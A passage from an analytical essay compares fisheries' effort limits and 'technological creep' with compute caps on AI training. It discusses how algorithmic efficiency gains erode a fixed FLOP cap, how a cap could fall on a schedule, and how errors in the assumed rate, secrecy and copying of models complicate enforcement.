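The size of the margin is unknown because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. MIRI's researchers call their threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a bigger gamble because it is 1,000 times higher. If efficiency tripled every year and the cap stayed the same, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would after about two years be as effective as a 10²⁸ FLOP run was at the start.

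Yearly reviews would leave the cap far from its intended level for much of the year. If members of Miotti's treaty set the right cap in January and g were 3, the cap would allow three times the intended effective compute by the end of December. They could set it a third as high in January so that it was right at the end of December, but it would then be too strict for most of the year. Monthly cuts would keep the cap much closer to the intended level. They would need to be about 9% if g were 3, 14% if it were 6 and 21% if it were 16. With g at 3, efficiency rises by almost 10% in a month, about as much as in three years of fishing creep at 3.2% a year. Queensland's scientists generally update their estimates of fishing power every three years, so an equally prompt AI regulator would have to update its estimate monthly.

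Training runs can last for months, so a falling cap would also need a rule about which date counts. A cap that fell by a factor of 3 each year would drop by 24% during a three-month run. Using the cap in force on the start date would be easier for developers, who could otherwise break the law partway through a run, but it would also encourage them to start long runs just before a cut.

A schedule agreed in advance would at least spare governments a new negotiation each time. CCSBT sets its creep allowance for southern bluefin tuna in advance partly for this reason. None of the four drafts contains such a schedule. Their caps stay the same until someone acts, so a government that wanted a looser limit would only have to block a decision.

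### When the assumed rate is wrong

A schedule is only as good as the rate behind it. If the regulator assumes one rate and the true rate is another, the error after t years is:

effective level ÷ intended level = (true growth ÷ assumed growth)ᵗ

In this formula, creep of 4% a year is a growth factor of 1.04. If a fishery regulator corrects for 2% creep when the actual rate is 4%, effective effort after ten years is (1.04 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰, or 1.21 times the intended level. An excess of 21% can harm a stock, but the regulator has had a decade of surveys and catch records in which to notice it.

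Now suppose an AI regulator corrects for efficiency gains of 3 times a year when the true rate is 6 times. Effective compute would double every year relative to the target. It would be more than 21% too high in less than four months, and after five years it would be 2⁵, or 32, times the target, even though the regulator would have cut the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹.

The assumed rate is half the true rate in both examples, but it is a percentage in the fishing example and a growth factor in the AI example. The results differ so much because the ratio of the true growth factor to the assumed one compounds, and that ratio is about 1.02 in fishing and 2 in AI.

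The next table shows effective compute after two years as a multiple of the intended level, so 1 means the correction was right.

| | True growth 3 times | True growth 6 times | True growth 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator assumes 3 times | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Regulator assumes 6 times | 0.25 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Regulator assumes 16 times | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1 |

All three rates come from serious estimates published in 2024 and 2025, so errors of this size are realistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an even wider full range. If a regulator used the paper's central figure of 6 and the true figure were 50, effective compute would be about eight times too high after one year. If efficiency had not grown at all, the cap would be six times stricter than intended.

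Cuts based on a correct average can still fail when progress comes in jumps. Suppose g is normally 3, the regulator cuts the cap to a third of its level every year, and then someone invents a method as good as the transformer. Effective compute jumps to 7.2 times the target. If ordinary progress continues at the same pace, the scheduled cuts offset only that progress, and the excess remains. To remove it, the regulator has to notice the jump and make a separate cut to about a seventh of the current cap. The emergency power in the MIRI draft would suit this case if both governments confirmed the cut within 30 days.

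Officials need measurements to notice a jump. Under the MIRI draft, they could examine and test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues say would keep officials "(somewhat)" up to date on any progress that continued despite the research ban. Comparing models trained with the same number of operations in different years would give them something like a fishery's research survey, but it would miss methods that companies kept secret or used only in illegal runs.

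Regulators could also choose a rate near the top of the plausible range and accept that the cap might be too strict. MIRI's researchers favour this kind of caution, although they admit that too low a threshold would deny people a lot of useful AI. Regulators can later raise a cap that is too low, but lowering one that is too high would not undo the training runs it had allowed, and people may already have copied the resulting models.

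## Where the fisheries comparison fits AI and where it does not

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of limits on fishing effort with caps on AI compute. The parallel is therefore an inference from two separate bodies of research, and no specialist in either field seems to have tested it. The closest published comparison is Ridoux's *ICT within limits compared with fisheries within limits*, a short 2024 abstract about the environmental impact of digital technology. It proposes that Europe regulate digital technology as it regulates fishing, with a limit on the technology's total greenhouse gas emissions and caps on the mass and power of equipment. A personal computer, for example, might have to weigh less than a kilogram and use less than 10 watts.

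Ridoux takes these units from the EU's fishing rules, which measure fleets by tonnage and engine power. Ridoux doesn't discuss technological creep in the abstract. Creep matters little for an environmental limit, because a 10-watt computer that performs more operations every year still uses 10 watts.

A carbon cap, unlike a compute cap, doesn't loosen as methods improve, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much damage from an efficient factory as from a wasteful one. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs, modelled on the EU's carbon market, but accepts that "compute is not harm" and warns against pushing the analogy too far. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same computation, much as larger trawlers in Queensland use more effort units per day. However, the number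 of permits would depend on safety evaluations and would not automatically rise with efficiency.

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium, another physical input that governments track. A day at sea is a closer match to computing power than carbon is, because the yield of both rises while the regulator's count stays the same.

### Free inputs, private records and late corrections

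A boat owner in British Columbia whose tonnage was limited could still buy more gear, and a developer whose FLOP are limited could likewise buy better data, hire more researchers or run more experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small-scale tests to compare the gains from better data with those from better model design. Their data ranged from a 2019 collection of web pages to recent collections that are far larger and more carefully filtered. Most of the gain came from the data, although they call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most progress in AI software. A compute cap counts the operations in a training run regardless of the data used, just as a limit on hooks applies regardless of the bait.

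Experiments may be the largest unrestricted input, because most of the draft caps apply to single training runs or models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. A cap on run size would not restrict most experimental work as long as each experiment stayed below the limit.

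The regulated companies also hold the records that a regulator would need. In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, scientists estimate fishing power partly from gear surveys that owners fill in. AI companies publish little equivalent information. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their subject. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024, and no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that help with research.

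Fishery regulators usually know the fishing effort but have to estimate the fish stock. In AI, outsiders can test a released model but often don't know how much computation went into it. Enforcing a cap would provide that figure, because inspectors would have to measure each run. But a cap would also give developers a reason to hide their progress, since a high measured rate of progress would lead to a lower cap. An AI company could keep its best methods out of any run that officials planned to test, much as the Irish skipper held back the propeller during an EU engine check.

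In both fields, corrections for efficiency gains come after the gains have happened. The fishing power model for the northern prawn fleet is fitted without the latest two years of data. At the fleet's long-run rate of 3.6% a year, fishing power grows by about 7% in that time. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, the same delay would leave a ninefold gain uncorrected.

Early trials can give fishery regulators some warning of new gear. According to Hoyle, a few Japanese boats fishing for southern bluefin tuna were testing nylon monofilament lines in 1995, and the lines soon spread to the whole fleet. Early trials in AI can be harder to interpret. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so an important invention may look minor when researchers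 first test it.

### Scarcity slows fishing but not AI

Falling fish stocks partly offset better technology. That is why the worldwide catch per watt-day was lower in 2012 than in 1950 in the figures from Bell and colleagues.

Scarcity limits the catch, but better technology lets the fleet deplete the stock further before that limit takes effect. A unit of effort earns a profit of pqB − c, where p is the price of fish, q is catchability, B is the size of the stock and c is the cost of the effort. Fishing therefore stops paying when the stock falls to c ÷ (pq). If catchability doubles, that break-even level halves.

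Training an AI model does not use up anything comparable to a fish stock. A developer who finds a better method gets its full benefit, and the method works just as well for the next developer. The closest parallels to a shrinking stock are that new ideas may become harder to find and good training data may run short. Either could slow progress, but neither gets worse simply because developers use a method more.

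AI software may also have a great deal of room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares the computation needed to train AI with what a human brain performs over a lifetime, then adds an allowance for learning more efficiently than people do. It concludes that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹², with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ for training alone. At threefold growth a year, a factor of 10¹² would take about 25 years. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and progress could slow long before any physical limit.

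AI can also speed up its own improvement. A larger catch can pay for a better boat but can't help design it, while AI systems already help researchers write and test code. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate without more staff or computation, each one-point rise on their chosen capability scale would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and conclude that progress has probably not reached that stage, although the effect seems to be getting stronger. If it passed 15%, a regulator could no longer assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate, even approximately.

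### Recovery and copying

A fishery that exceeds its limit can often recover, as haddock did on Georges Bank, though cod in the Gulf of Maine have not. A regulator who discovers that catchability was higher than expected can usually reduce fishing and give the stock time to grow.

Some AI risks may not allow this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

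A finished model is a file. The largest leading models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, and training creates many copies on different chips. A company could delete a dangerous model, but no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. To contain it, officials would therefore have to monitor much smaller sites than those a training cap covers.

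These ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and Barnett works at MIRI, which wants to halt advanced AI development. They also matter mainly for models with capabilities that could cause a disaster soon after someone first achieves them, and experts disagree about how likely such capabilities are. If efficiency gains let a developer produce a slightly better translation system under the cap, the extra capability does no lasting harm.

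Techniques are hard to take back in fishing too, since a skipper cannot unlearn where the good grounds are. Fishing differs from AI in that fish can reproduce, so stocks can recover even while boats keep their improved technology, provided the regulator cuts effort far enough.

New techniques also spread faster in software than in fishing. GPS took about four years to spread through the northern prawn fleet, and skippers needed more time to get the full benefit of their plotters. An AI developer can use a published method in its next training run without waiting for a supplier to install anything. But companies keep some methods secret, and a complicated method may take time to copy.

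Slow adoption helps a fishery regulator because fishing pressure depends on the whole fleet. If one boat in a fleet of 100 equal boats doubles its fishing power, total pressure rises by only 1%. An AI cap, however, is meant to stop any single developer from building a model above a certain level. If one developer in 100 doubles its training efficiency, that developer can build a model with twice the intended effective compute, whatever the other 99 do.

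An AI regulator therefore needs to know the efficiency of the best developer, which an average across companies would understate. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency: more developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can reach a higher level. Under a fixed cap, the second effect raises the capability of the best model that anyone can legally train. The first lets more developers train a model that capable, which makes enforcement harder.

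### The missing target

Fishery regulators can aim for the fishing pressure that gives the largest sustainable catch. Fishing less leaves fish uncaught that the fleet could safely have taken, while fishing more shrinks the stock and lowers the long-run catch, so boat owners eventually lose from overfishing. Regulators often get the target wrong or set it too high for political reasons, but scientists can estimate it from the biology of the stock.

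There is no agreed way to calculate a safe level of AI capability. Barnett writes that researchers struggle to translate test results into a level of risk, which makes it hard to set clear limits on capability. A creep correction can hold effective compute at its starting level, but it cannot show whether that level was safe, and even a perfect correction would preserve any error in the original cap.

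Fishery regulators who are unsure where to set a limit can cut effort, watch the stock and adjust. Ridoux admires EU regulators for starting before they had a good solution and revising the policy as they learned. Progress was slow. By Ridoux's account, the EU still classed 88% of stocks as overfished in 2002, more than 20 years after the policy began. An AI regulator could learn from harmless overshoots in the same way. But if the first serious overshoot produced a model that no one could contain, the regulator would learn the right limit too late to apply it.

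The incentives differ too. Owners in Western Australia's lobster fishery landed fewer lobsters after the effort cuts, but their costs fell by more than their revenue. AI companies would save money on computation under a cap, and each might accept a limit that also bound its rivals. But while restraint now can give fishers a larger or more reliable catch later, it would not give AI companies a larger or more reliable supply of AI capability. Their main long-run benefit would be a lower risk of disaster, which they would share with everyone else.

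### Does a cap slow the gains?

The formula for a falling cap treats efficiency growth as independent of the cap, but the cap may affect it. Researchers need computation to find and test better methods, so a cap could slow efficiency gains. It could also speed them up by making efficiency more valuable.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, represent the first possibility with a standard economic model of research:

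dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

A is training efficiency, and X is the computation that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ determines how much research speeds up when computation increases. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as X, so halving the growth rate of X also halves the growth rate of A.

If X stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year when X froze, and β is 1 (an illustrative value). Five years later, efficiency would be about 6.5 times its starting level, instead of the 243 times it would have reached if it had kept tripling. A cap that slowed progress this much would need far smaller yearly cuts.

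The model assumes that computation is the only scarce input to research, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. The model applies to the total computation used for experiments. A cap on single runs would not limit that total, so in this model it might not slow efficiency gains at all.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether companies can make up for a lack of research compute with more labour, human or automated. Their main model suggests that companies largely can, but a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggests that they hardly can. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

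*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, also leaves a full account of the uses of computation in research to later work. But it does include the fact that each unit of computation supplies more AI research as AI systems become more efficient. A limit on research computation would therefore also be subject to creep.

Gundlach and colleagues offer more direct evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. They trained language models that were tiny by current standards, with up to 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some were transformers and others used an older design called an LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2023, the researchers estimate that the switch to early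 transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

The researchers reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, 88% of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more at larger scale. They conclude that limits on computation, including regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

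The implications for a fixed cap depend on its level and on when new designs arrive. Suppose a regulator had capped training in 2017 at the 2023 scale, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The transformer, introduced that year, would have brought its full 352-fold gain to runs at the cap as soon as developers adopted it. All the other gains in the reconstruction multiply to about 9.5 (3,360 ÷ 352). Even if all of them had arrived in the following six years, efficiency would have grown by only 46% a year. At that rate, the compute needed to match a run at a 10²⁴ FLOP cap would take about 12 years to fall to 10²² FLOP, compared with about four at threefold annual growth. Progress under a fixed cap could therefore be slower than the usual estimates in most years, but with much larger jumps in others.

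The 46% figure may be too low. It is extrapolated from very small models, and the reconstruction's total gain is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate, perhaps because it leaves out improvements in data. If the missing gains also came after 2017, efficiency would have roughly doubled each year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target. But training time also falls when developers make better use of their chips, so the saving in FLOP may have been smaller.

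Discovering a method can take much less computation than the method later saves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the openly released models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used to develop each one. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

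The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, about 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft agreement. Clusters the draft leaves unmonitored would be enough to develop at least half of the innovations in the catalogue. This supports the drafters' decision to restrict research as well as computation.

These figures leave out failed experiments and the larger runs that often show whether a method is worth using. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, those larger runs matter a great deal. Researchers could still have invented the transformer under a strict cap, but they might have taken longer to recognise its value. The computation behind a new method has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding experiments that need almost no operations. On that trend, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and caps at that level may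 start to slow progress. MIRI's cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but it applies to each run, while Barnett adds up all the runs in a research paper, so many of those experiments would remain legal.

A binding cap could also make efficiency more valuable. Without a cap, a company would pay no more for a method that doubles efficiency than it would cost to double its computation. A company at the cap cannot legally double its computation, so the method may be worth much more to it. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards methods that need less computation to develop and work best in smaller training runs.

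*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points to DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the leading models despite restrictions on its Chinese developer's hardware. This shows that a company with limited hardware can still make rapid progress, but not that the restrictions caused the progress, because nobody knows what the company would have achieved with more chips.

A cap may also add little to developers' existing incentive to save computation. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that they already want to use less because they have to pay for it. *Cruxes for overhang* finds it hard to see why companies would pursue better algorithms only when they could not add computation. It is responding to the suggestion that leading models are inefficient because companies concentrate on scale, so a cap would lead them to find savings they had neglected. If some of those savings also worked at larger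 scale, lifting the cap later could cause a sudden jump in capability.

Evidence from fishing is mixed on whether limits speed up investment. Salmon seiners in British Columbia made up for limited tonnage by buying more gear, yet Pearse and Wilen found that the fishery's total capital grew more slowly after the licence limit than before. AI companies currently improve their models both by using more computation and by using it more efficiently. A cap would rule out the first option for their largest models, so efficiency could grow faster even if total spending on AI research fell.
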